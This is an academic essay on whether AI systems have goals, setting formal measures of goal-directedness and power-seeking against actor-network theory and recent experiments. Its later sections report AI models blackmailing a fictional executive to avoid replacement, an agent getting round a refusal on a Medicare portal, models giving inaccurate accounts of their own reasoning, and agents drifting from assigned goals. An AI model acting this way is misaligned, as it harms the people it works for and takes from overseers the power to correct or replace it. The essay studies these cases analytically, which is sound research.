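Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this dependence on a choice of boundary affects every part of agency. They start from conditions close to those that Barandiaran and colleagues set for living things. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt in light of those goals. For each condition, they say, an observer must make a choice beforehand, and they call these choices together a reference frame.

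On the boundary, they recall the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who may count the stick as part of himself or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes, as Kenton and colleagues had already said. On goals, they point out that even a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal, 20 °C, fits the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with any behaviour. On adaptation, they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who thought that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The learning planner's schedules change as it gathers evidence, but it always produces the same schedule from the same complete history, so one can also describe it as a fixed rule.

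Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they have not shown that every frame is as good as any other, and their comparison with reference frames in physics suggests a less sceptical conclusion. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or the platform, but one can still tell which of two passengers running along the same carriage is faster. Similarly, if one applies the same boundary to both heating devices, the learning planner adapts wherever the thermostat does, and in some cases where the thermostat does not. The thermostat would be the more adaptive of the two only if one included the engineer with it and excluded the learning routine from the planner. Abel and colleagues also say that observers might choose frames by how well they predict and explain, as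 Dennett proposed, which would rule out such lopsided choices.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their less damaging objections to MEG, they imagine a mouse in a grid with a black hole instead of cheese, where every path ends the same way, and argue that random movement becomes indistinguishable from optimal pursuit. But the formula gives this mouse a score of zero, which is sensible for a goal that cannot be missed. If every schedule meets the goal, $N$ equals $M$ and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

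Their objection about how finely goals are specified is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may or may not want cheese it can only eat tomorrow. Telling these goals apart requires specifying each one precisely, which Rajcic and Søgaard doubt is practical outside toy examples. The heating table supports their doubt, because both devices' scores depended heavily on how narrowly the goal was worded. The tenant's instruction to "keep the house comfortable" would be even harder to turn into a utility function.

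Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual formal models contain one agent in surroundings that do not respond to it. When two mice race for the same cheese, each should consider what the other will do, including whether a move away from the cheese is a bluff, and the calculations quickly become too long to carry out. Heating planners could face the same difficulty. If a million households preheated at 16:00, the electricity company would probably move its expensive hours, and each planner's best schedule would depend on all the others. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend using simulations to study how goal-directed behaviour arises among many interacting agents, instead of assuming that an internal goal causes it.

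An alternative is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had been rewarded occasionally or continually during training. Xu and Rivera assumed that occasional reward produces more goal-directed models. Rajcic and Søgaard think this method avoids some difficulties, since nobody has to define every goal in advance, but it still depends on examples that someone has already classified as goal-directed. In the heating planner, a programmer can point to the line that contains the temperature limits and the equation that represents the house, but nobody can yet read a language model that way.

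The measurements still have value. The observer chooses which goals and changes to test, but the system's behaviour determines the result. Whether the house ends the evening at 9.6 °C or 16 °C, for example, does not depend on anyone's idea of a goal. It would therefore be misleading to call the measurements subjective, and wrong to call them objective without qualification.

### Wanting, being able and acting alone

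A system may do poorly because it does not pursue the goal or because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt and colleagues, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard describe, separate these two causes by first testing the system's abilities under controlled conditions. They then calculate the best result those abilities allow and compare it with what the system does on the full task. A test of the tenant's AI agent would check whether it can read a tariff, add up a bill and write an e-mail. If it can do all three but leaves the household on an expensive tariff, lack of ability does not explain the result.

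Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems on four other dimensions, including autonomy, which they define as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt their autonomy scale from the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as its principal dictates. They grade systems because officials who apply identical rules to very different systems will obstruct harmless ones or leave dangerous ones unsupervised. They present the grades for particular systems, including AlphaGo and a driverless car, as profiles instead of adding them into one total.

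A profile suits the heating devices better than a single rank. A thermostat can run for twenty years without consulting anyone, so in one sense it needs less direction than an AI agent that stops for the tenant's approval before every e-mail. But the thermostat has much simpler goals than the AI agent and is much less general, meaning that it can take on a narrower range of tasks. The planner has a more complex goal than the thermostat but is no more general. MEG would miss much of this, because it measures how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal and doesn't account for the difficulty of understanding an instruction.

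Fourie's typology, from August 2026, classifies what kind of agent something is, which none of these scales can do. It asks whether the agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or nonhuman. Fourie regards three of the eight combinations as conventional, such as the corporation as a collective legal agent, three as contested, and two as controversial. The two controversial combinations are the ones that would apply to a single AI system. A system could get the highest score for goal-directedness without having any legal status, while a corporation has legal status whatever its score. Fourie separates legal from moral agency because an AI system's actions might need to have legal consequences even if the system falls far short of being a moral agent.

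All the formal measures also leave out what it is like, if anything, to have a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, whose functional definition builds on that of Kenton and colleagues, deliberately sets experience aside. The measures also do not record whose goal it is. If the tenant resets the planner's limits, a new calculation may show that the planner pursues the new goal as strongly as the old one. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that this is why the planner does not act, since nothing is good or bad for the planner itself.

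Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the system's surroundings, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be too large for complicated systems. MacDermott and colleagues add that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, since the text consists of its own actions. Researchers have to choose effects in the world instead, which for the tenant's agent might include the bill, the temperature and the landlord's reply. If the agent were working towards something they had not thought to include, its score could be misleadingly low.

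## Whether actor-network theory can tell a thermostat from a planner

The formal tests start from a candidate goal or a change in the surroundings, whereas ANT researchers start from traces, the marks a thing leaves on the course of events. Latour refused to call anything an agency if it had left no traces. Traces are enough to tell the tenant's two heating devices apart, because the planner's heating follows the electricity price and the thermostat's does not. They are less help with two systems that have behaved identically so far but are about to diverge.

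### Two planners and a cold night

Two planners could have different goals. The comfort planner, already described, puts staying between 19 and 21 °C ahead of lowering the bill. The thrift planner never buys electricity at the higher rate, and keeps the house as close to that range as it can with electricity bought at the lower rate. On a mild evening, both planners would follow the schedule already worked out, with a bill of 2, so their records would be identical over a whole autumn of mild evenings.

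Then a cold night comes, and the house loses one degree an hour with the heating off and gains only two-thirds of a degree an hour with it on. Both planners have the weather forecast, so their models of the house are correct. Heating only during the cheap hours no longer provides enough heat.

| | Mild evening, either planner | Cold night, comfort planner | Cold night, thrift planner |
|---|---|---|---|
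| Heating at the ordinary rate | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Heating at the higher rate | none | 1 hour | none |
| Temperature at 20:00 | 19.0 °C | 19.3 °C | 17.7 °C |
| Temperature at 21:00 | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Bill | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The thrift planner ranked money above warmth all along, but had no occasion to act on it. In symbols, let $S$ be the situations that both planners have met, and let $\pi(s)$ be what a planner does in situation $s$. Then

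$$\pi_{\text{comfort}}(s)=\pi_{\text{thrift}}(s)\ \text{ for every } s \text{ in } S, \qquad \pi_{\text{comfort}}(s^{*})\neq\pi_{\text{thrift}}(s^{*}),$$

where $s^{*}$ is the cold night, which is not in $S$. Any description that depends only on what happened in $S$ must come out the same for both planners. It therefore cannot include the one fact that a tenant choosing between them in October would want to know.

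Other approaches share part of this problem, because no finite record settles what a thing will do next. MacDermott and colleagues' score would also be the same for both planners if researchers computed it only from mild evenings. The narrower charge against ANT is that, on Latour's criterion, the thrift planner's priority is not an agency until the cold night, because until then it has made no difference to anything. Someone who believes that systems have goals can already say in October that the planners may differ in a way nobody has yet discovered.

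The political theorist Chandler, in *Actor Network Theory and Sensing Governance*, finds the same preference in how some authorities now govern. He credits Latour with directing attention to unforeseen interactions instead of deep causes, and links this to "sensing governance", in which authorities respond to effects. The alarms that Jason Kwon described to the Australian parliament are an example, because they go off after a model has used the internet in an unexpected way. They are worth having, but a company could not use them to decide which of two models is safer to release if both have behaved well so far.

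However, the charge is weaker than it looks for the heating planners. Documents are traces too, and Latour sent researchers to engineers' workshops because people there still talk about what a device is for. In the programmer's office, the rule against buying at the higher rate is a line of code, and people there probably once argued about it with the sales department. An ANT researcher who followed the thrift planner back to its makers would find the difference in summer.

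That approach doesn't work when nobody wrote the goal down. The developers of the language model in the tenant's AI agent wrote a training procedure, and if the model now ranks a low bill above a warm house, no line of the program contains that ranking. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that learned their behaviour, which are also the systems people most want to predict.

### A rule of method, a trial and a repertoire

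Defenders of ANT can answer, as Sayes did, that symmetry only determines where a study starts. Latour (1999) described ANT as more a method than an alternative theory of society. He blamed most misunderstandings on the pairing of "actor" with "network", which reminded sociologists of their old quarrel over agency and structure. Diana Coole, a political theorist quoted by Crowley, makes the same point about fairly conventional agents. Researchers may well find some, but their emergence "has to be traced and not presumed", and their capacities will probably turn out to be more partial and provisional than liberals or Marxists assume.

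This answers the complaint that ANT makes everything equal, because a researcher who began with the same vocabulary for the thermostat and the planner would still finish with different descriptions. A doctor may likewise ask every patient the same questions and reach different diagnoses. But any difference must be supported by evidence, and there is none yet from the two planners.

The obvious remedy is to produce some traces. Latour's definition of an actor already refers to what some trial would allow an observer to detect. If "would" includes trials that nobody has run, the two planners differ even in October, because they would behave differently on a cold night. This reading is generous, though in tension with his demand for traces, and it gives ANT researchers good reason to experiment. The landlord could open all the windows at four o'clock and watch what the two devices do.

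He would have to know to open the windows, though, because several other reasonable trials would miss the difference. If the electricity company moved the expensive hours to the morning, both planners would heat the house before breakfast. If it doubled the higher rate, both would carry on as before. Even the reversed-wiring test would fail to separate planners that could learn, because both would discover that the heater was cooling the house and leave it off. Only a conflict between warmth and money would reveal the difference. A researcher would think of creating one after wondering whether the two planners rank warmth and money differently, which is a hypothesis about goals. ANT researchers are free to form that hypothesis, but the instruction to follow traces doesn't suggest it.

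Annemarie Mol, a Dutch ethnographer and philosopher who works with ANT, would see no obstacle here. In *Actor-Network Theory* (2010) she denies that ANT is a coherent theoretical framework and suggests it may be "an adaptable, open repository", a list of terms and a set of sensitivities that help people tell cases, draw contrasts and move stories from one setting to another. She says ANT writers play with their terms rather than define them. If AI agents make "goal" or "plan" a useful word, researchers can add it to the list and try it out case by case.

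They may not need a new word, since Latour's "program of action" already consists of instructions that could replace the device. For the thrift planner, good instructions would cover what to do on a cold night. But instructions based on the mild evenings alone ("heat from four to five and from eight to nine") would replace either planner equally well, so the analyst must guess or ask the maker.

Mol's reply is persuasive about what ANT researchers may do, and it refutes the charge that they can never describe a planner. But a word that helps to forecast behaviour has to exclude some behaviour, and a researcher who only plays with "goal" can fit it to whatever happens on the cold night. If she instead defines it precisely enough that her forecast could be wrong, she has borrowed a concept from engineers and philosophers of action, and that concept, rather than ANT, separates planners from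 thermostats.

### Inferring what has left no trace

In *What Is an Environmental Problem?* (2021), the geographer Andrew Barry weighs the strengths and limits of ANT's empiricism, its reliance on what observers can record. He draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of abduction, in which someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Barry observes that emerging environmental problems often lead people to infer hidden causes in this way, which may or may not have produced the problem.

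For example, when fish die in a river, residents may suspect a leaking pipe at the factory upstream, though nobody has seen one. A researcher who recorded only observable traces could report their suspicion, but she could not treat the leak itself as a participant until someone dug up the pipe, and people dig only because they suspect a leak. She is still right not to take the residents' word for it, because a heatwave may have killed the fish.

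A goal that a system has not yet acted on is like the unseen pipe, but there may be no evidence of it comparable to the dead fish. Abduction needs a surprising fact to start from, and the planners' mild evenings provide none. On the Medicare portal, however, OpenAI's agent got round a refusal in a way surprising enough for people to look for an explanation. One hypothesis is that the agent tends to keep pursuing a task after a refusal. Another is that nothing in its input made the refusal look final. Each predicts different behaviour on the next website, so the inference is useful even before anyone knows which is right. Barry's point therefore suggests an amendment to ANT that most of its users could accept, which is to include suspected causes, label them as suspected, and state what evidence would rule them out.

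### Adding "seeking" to the list

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), published online in *Thesis Eleven* in June, is the most direct attempt to extend ANT's list of verbs to AI. It adds "seek" to verbs such as "allow" and "encourage", which Latour used to describe the influence of things. The article offers a "new materialist account" of chatbots and aims to separate the term "power-seeking" from apocalyptic talk about the future risks of AI.

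According to Bareis and Ackerl, people who warn of existential risk discuss AI as a potentially autonomous agent and worry that power-seeking intelligences will take over critical infrastructure or humanity as a whole. Bareis and Ackerl think this narrative already affects policy decisions and creates political commitments that are hard to undo. A sociologist who shares their concern has a good reason to want a word for what chatbots do to people now.

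Adding "seek" to Latour's list of verbs does not by itself distinguish a planner from a thermostat, because English speakers already use the word for very different things. They say that a missile seeks heat and that a regulation seeks to reduce emissions. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course by feedback, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. A regulation has no such feedback, and "seeks" is shorthand for what its drafters wanted. The verb would distinguish the planner only with a condition attached, for instance that whatever seeks would change its methods if they stopped working.

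Suppose a chatbot ends every reply with a question, and its users stay longer and come to rely on it. "The chatbot seeks influence" is a fair summary of the effect and doesn't require a hidden will, but it fits two quite different machines. In one, the company has put "always end with a question" into the chatbot's instructions. In the other, training has rewarded long conversations, and the model would turn to flattery or cliffhangers if questions began to put people off. Their transcripts could match for months. A tester could try to tell them apart by having some test users leave whenever they were asked a question and checking whether the model changed its approach.

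### Power as room for many goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave power-seeking a mathematical sense in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over goals that nobody has specified:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\right]$$

$s$ is the situation a system is in, and $R$ is a randomly drawn goal, expressed as a reward for each situation. $V^{*}_{R}(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which no choice can affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

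Suppose the tenant's AI agent can sign one of two electricity contracts. The fixed contract ties the household permanently to a single tariff. The open contract lets it move later, once and permanently, to any of three other tariffs. We don't know the agent's goal, so we assign each of the four tariffs a random reward between 0 and 1. The fixed contract is then worth 1/2 on average. The open contract is worth the best of three random numbers, which averages 3/4, so it confers more power. The open contract also gives access to the best of the four tariffs in three cases out of four, so an agent patient enough to ignore the delay would sign it for three-quarters of its possible goals, even though none of those goals includes keeping options open.

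Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this for environments with a certain kind of symmetry. Being switched off usually leaves a system with only one possible future, so an ideal reasoner would have reason to avoid it under most goals. The theorem covers ideal reasoners with randomly chosen goals and does not show that training produces systems that behave this way. A badly trained agent might, for example, sign the fixed contract because it came first on the page.

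Turner's definition of power-seeking excludes some cases that the verb "seek" alone would include. By this definition, an action seeks power to the extent that it leads to situations from which more goals can be achieved. A missile that flies into its target can achieve nothing further, so it seeks heat but not power. A regulation takes no actions, though an agency may gain options when a regulation extends its mandate.

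The formula rates a situation by what an ideal reasoner could do there, so it does not identify what sort of thing is making the choice. A coin that happened to pick the contract that leaves more options open would have taken the power-seeking action. To conclude that an agent tends to seek power, an experimenter would have to change which contract leaves more options open and see whether the agent's choice follows.

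Sociologists usually use "power" differently, to mean an advantage that some people or groups have over others. Crowley treats it as a difference between participants and quotes Latour's aim of understanding "the practical means that allow some collectives to dominate others". A chatbot that makes millions of people dependent on one company increases that company's power in this sense, even if the model never makes a choice that widens its own options. An AI agent that kept a copy of a password it no longer needed would have gained power in Turner's sense before it affected anyone. The sociological sense suits studying what chatbots do in ordinary use. But the unused password resembles the thrift planner's priority, and a researcher who waited until it affected somebody would notice it too late.

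### Crowley's alliances

Crowley sees a stand-off between defenders of a uniquely human agency and theorists of distributed agency. The first group thinks that only conscious intention and sovereign will can make politics effective. Critics say the second has no workable account of political action. Crowley tries to keep part of each position, arguing that agency always belongs to a mixed group of participants, which can still take sides and make decisive changes.

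Crowley thinks Hornborg and Malm have largely misread their opponents. Malm reserves acting for beings with minds, which can project themselves into the future. Crowley replies that Bennett and her fellow political theorist William Connolly were mostly asking people to act more attentively, and that Connolly reserves "complex agency" for humans and calls other things "micro-agents". He concedes that a full account of politics must include conflict, and that Latour has trouble accommodating it.

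To explain how a group comes to act, Crowley distinguishes an array, all the beings that happen to be present in a situation, from an alliance, the subset whose joint activity turns out to matter. In the tenant's house, the array would include the wallpaper and the cat, but the alliance that lowered the bill consisted of the tariff, the planner, the walls and a tenant who kept the windows shut. Crowley chose "alliance" because it is more precise than Bennett's "assemblage", a word for any loose grouping, which can make all contributions look equivalent. He also denies that extending agency beyond humans means counting cows, vacuum cleaners and whirlwinds equally. He wants "more and better differentiation" than a division between humans and everything else can provide.

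His condition is that nobody may rank capacities in advance by the kind of being that has them. That is a sensible precaution against prejudices such as the assumption that no machine could write a tactful letter. But he also holds that participants' capacities are functions of their relative positions in an alliance, and the heating devices count against this. If the tenant replaces the planner with the thermostat, keeping the same walls and tariff, the preheating stops. If she takes the planner to a friend's house, it preheats there. Position matters, since the planner could not save money under a flat tariff, but the planner keeps much of its capacity when it is moved.

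Another difficulty is that, in Crowley's account, participants become participants only through the action, so an analyst identifies an alliance largely after the event. He adds that an alliance is strongly emergent, meaning that nobody could deduce its properties from those of its parts, even in principle, and that nothing in the array determined its appearance. Strong emergence may suit a revolution, but it is not needed to explain the cold night, because anyone with the two programs and the forecast can work out the temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree.

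Crowley comes closest to describing the planner when he discusses decisions. He treats a decision as a commitment to one possible future over another, made by the alliance as a whole, and does not require the conscious mind that philosophers have usually placed behind it. The planner also commits to one future over another, and nobody has reason to suppose that it is conscious. But it does so by representing both futures and comparing their costs inside one component. Malm linked looking ahead to having a mind, and Crowley loosened that link by spreading the decision across a group. A simple program for scheduling a heater breaks the link even though a single component makes the decision.

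Crowley's proposal is more useful for assigning responsibility, which he divides according to each participant's contribution. His "eminent sites of accountability" are places in an alliance where it makes sense to demand an answer, and the concept fits the Medicare breach well enough. OpenAI was one such site and the server was not, though both contributed. This answers the political objection that distributed agency excuses everyone, but not the forecasting objection, because identifying an alliance after an event doesn't help prevent that event.

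### A study that could decide it

Mol's reply and the use of trials show that ANT researchers can distinguish a thermostat from a planner. They can change the tariff or read the program, and they can describe the difference without deciding what either device is in itself. A narrower objection remains for systems whose records match and whose goals their makers did not write down. ANT's own terms give a researcher no reason to expect such systems to diverge and little guidance on which trial to run. A test would have to find out whether this limitation matters in practice or whether good fieldworkers make up for it.

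Researchers could randomly assign experienced ANT fieldworkers to two groups and give both the same set of systems. The set should contain a thermostat, a timer, the comfort and thrift planners, and several AI agents that have similar records but may have different priorities because they were trained differently. Some pairs must behave identically in ordinary use. One group would use ANT's existing terms, while the other would also write down a goal for each system and what would count as evidence against it. Each group could request the same small number of trials. Both would then give probabilities for what every system would do in situations that the organisers had chosen in advance and kept secret, such as a cold night or a website that blocks access.

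Half of each group should also see the source code and design documents. If the documents remove the difference between the groups for the planners but not for the AI agents, the surviving charge is about right. If the group that makes predictions without referring to goals does just as well on the AI agents, the charge fails for them too, and following traces was enough. The organisers should also score a simple forecast that every system will keep doing what it did before, since it might be more accurate than both groups.

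Some ANT researchers would decline to take part, because they do not regard prediction as the purpose of a description. That is reasonable for the history of hinges and scallops, where nothing remains to be forecast. A fieldworker who studies a live AI agent has less reason to decline, since the tenant, the landlord and the electricity company are already forecasting its behaviour and acting on their forecasts.

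## Whether present AI agents plan and hold goals

Researchers have run some trials of this kind on language models, and a few have examined the models' internal calculations. Their results bear on two popular claims. Sceptics say that a language model only continues text plausibly, so any motive in its output echoes motives in what people have written. Others say that AI agents pursue goals, and some of these people fear that those goals include the agents' own survival.

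Planning, keeping to a goal over time and having a goal of one's own are different abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The tenant's agent could plan several steps to cut her bill and still lose track of that aim after a month of e-mails. It could also keep to the aim for a year without having any aim except the one she typed. To have a goal of its own, it would need to keep doing something that its instructions did not call for, such as cutting the bill of a neighbour who had asked only for warmth.

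### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one token at a time, but it could still plan ahead. Researchers often test for this with rhyming couplets, because the first line determines the sound the second must end on. A model could improvise, writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction and concludes that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvises.

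In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui tested three families of openly available models, Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3, on rhyming couplets. Given the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Ma and Rui trained a simple classifier to predict the rhyming word from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. The classifier did well on the largest model in each family at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

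Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, although the classifier could detect the rhyme at their line breaks too. Information can be present in a system without affecting what it does. For example, an engineer could estimate a room's temperature from the warmth of the thermostat's casing, although the casing plays no part in the switching.

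The models that did not switch kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote. They could have been planning or improvising, since changing that word would change the rhyme in either case. To tell which, researchers have to examine the words leading up to the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They define a model as planning if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". When they switched off the internal features that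 represented the coming word, models that had succeeded with "an" did worse. Strengthening those features corrected many of the failures.

This is good evidence of planning, but only a word or so ahead. The couplets gave weaker results. When the researchers pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40 per cent of the time, whereas they rhymed about 60 per cent of the time without interference. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

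Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had reached a more generous conclusion in January, in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 open models and called hidden planning a "universal mechanism", present even in models with one billion parameters. In one example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It restored the original rhyme more often than chance.

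The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they test for different things. Maar and colleagues' deletion test checks whether a line leads towards its rhyme at all, and a phrase near the end, such as "in a golden", may be enough for that. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a new plan produces a line that better suits that plan. They also found signs that the larger models prepare short phrases such as "in the night". So most of these models probably look a few words ahead without organising the whole line around its end.

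Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, seems to plan a rhyme before it writes the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". They then inserted a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, inserting "green" changed the entire line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

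TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the discovery as evidence against the view that AI models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. That is fair for this model and this task, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude because its internal workings are not public, though Ma and Rui found a similar result in Gemma-3-27B.

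### Plans inside a game-playing network

Sokoban requires much more foresight than writing a couplet, because the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without any explicit model of how the game works.

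They guessed that a network that planned would track two things for each square: the direction from which it would next step there, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Simple classifiers could read both from the network's activity far more accurately than they could predict them from the board alone. Together, the readings traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network appeared to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate.

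Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as squares it would never enter and the start of the long route as its next direction. The network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on which layer they altered. The same kind of change to the planned path of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. Random changes of similar size worked about 30 per cent of the time for the network's own route and 4 to 32 per cent of the time for the box's.

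On this evidence, the network is a planner in the same sense as the heating planner, although its method came from training rather than from a programmer. Researchers could still find its plan and confirm the finding by changing the plan.

That would help with the comfort and thrift planners if training had produced them, but Bush and colleagues had advantages that an investigator of AI agents lacks. They knew the aim was to get boxes onto targets, and they could infer from the grid what a plan might consist of. Nobody has a comparable list of things to look for in a model deciding whether to write to a landlord.

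AI agents also plan in a more obvious way, by writing out steps that can guide what they do next. But models do not always describe their own processes correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools. Similarly, an agent's written account of why it did something is weak evidence of its motive.

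### Keeping to a goal that somebody else set

Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal "goal drift". *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in a simulated stock market and told them to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it, but when they took over the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. In an earlier study, *Technical Report* (2025), every agent drifted more in long tasks that required it to adapt under pressure. This appeared to be partly because the agents increasingly repeated patterns in the record.

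Resistance to pressure seems to have improved, but the inherited drift is awkward for the view that an agent keeps its goals inside itself. The heating planner's limits would stay the same whatever had happened before it took over. But if the tenant replaced the model in her AI agent and kept the old model's record, the new model might keep neglecting the bill because the old one had.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small mazes to a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as going right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers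 could also decode a rough map of the maze from the model's activity, showing the model's position and the goal.

Then they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It may have learned from text that people usually collect keys in games, though the experiment does not test that explanation. Nothing in a conventional shortest-path algorithm would favour the key.

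Both studies test how well agents keep to a goal, but an agent can also pursue the right goal without using its full ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) compares what models achieved with what their tested abilities should have allowed. The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent on average, in either direction. When asked only for the height of one block, models measured it several times and estimated it fairly well. When asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, every model measured each block fewer times, and most built worse towers than they could have.

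In one run, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it went ahead without them and built a poor set of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results somewhat, though not to the level its abilities allowed. The eight models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that diligence is a lasting trait of a model and does not depend on the particular instruction.

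Measuring a model's diligence can show how it pursues goals in general, but not which goals it has. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. They ran the experiments in March and April 2025 and excluded models that reasoned at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's responses. The low scores may therefore not apply to current agents.

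### Blackmail to avoid replacement

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model that Anthropic released between October 2025 and mid-May 2026 scored zero on a company test in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 per cent of its runs.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 post by Anthropic, describes a test in which a model manages a company's e-mail with instructions to promote American industry. The model reads that the company is changing direction, that an executive plans to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The models did not resort to blackmail when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict with the model's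 instructions. Some did when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic defined the behaviour as cases where "models independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". The models acted independently in that nobody told them to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had supplied the threat, the secret and the deadline, and left few other ways out. Anthropic acknowledged that placing so many important facts side by side might have had the effect of "Chekhov's gun", after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall must eventually go off. A model that continues text well would predict where such a story was going.

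Anthropic also argued that the problem was unlikely to be specific to one company, since models from every major developer it tested showed some of the behaviour. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. If that text contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off, models from different companies would learn the same pattern.

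Anthropic has since adopted much of this explanation. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the company now attributes the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic responded by training models on new material, including stories in which AI characters in similar predicaments behave well and explain why. The zero scores came after this training. If such stories can remove the behaviour, that supports the view that earlier stories helped to produce it.

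A goal learned from stories can still be real, however. A person can pick up ambition from novels and then pursue it for decades. A better test would keep the threat of replacement but remove the blackmail plot. The executive would have no secret, and the model would have some dull way to prevent its replacement, such as cancelling a calendar entry. If the model had only been following the blackmail story, it would have less reason to interfere. If it cancelled the entry, and found another way when testers blocked that one, a goal of staying in operation would be the better explanation.

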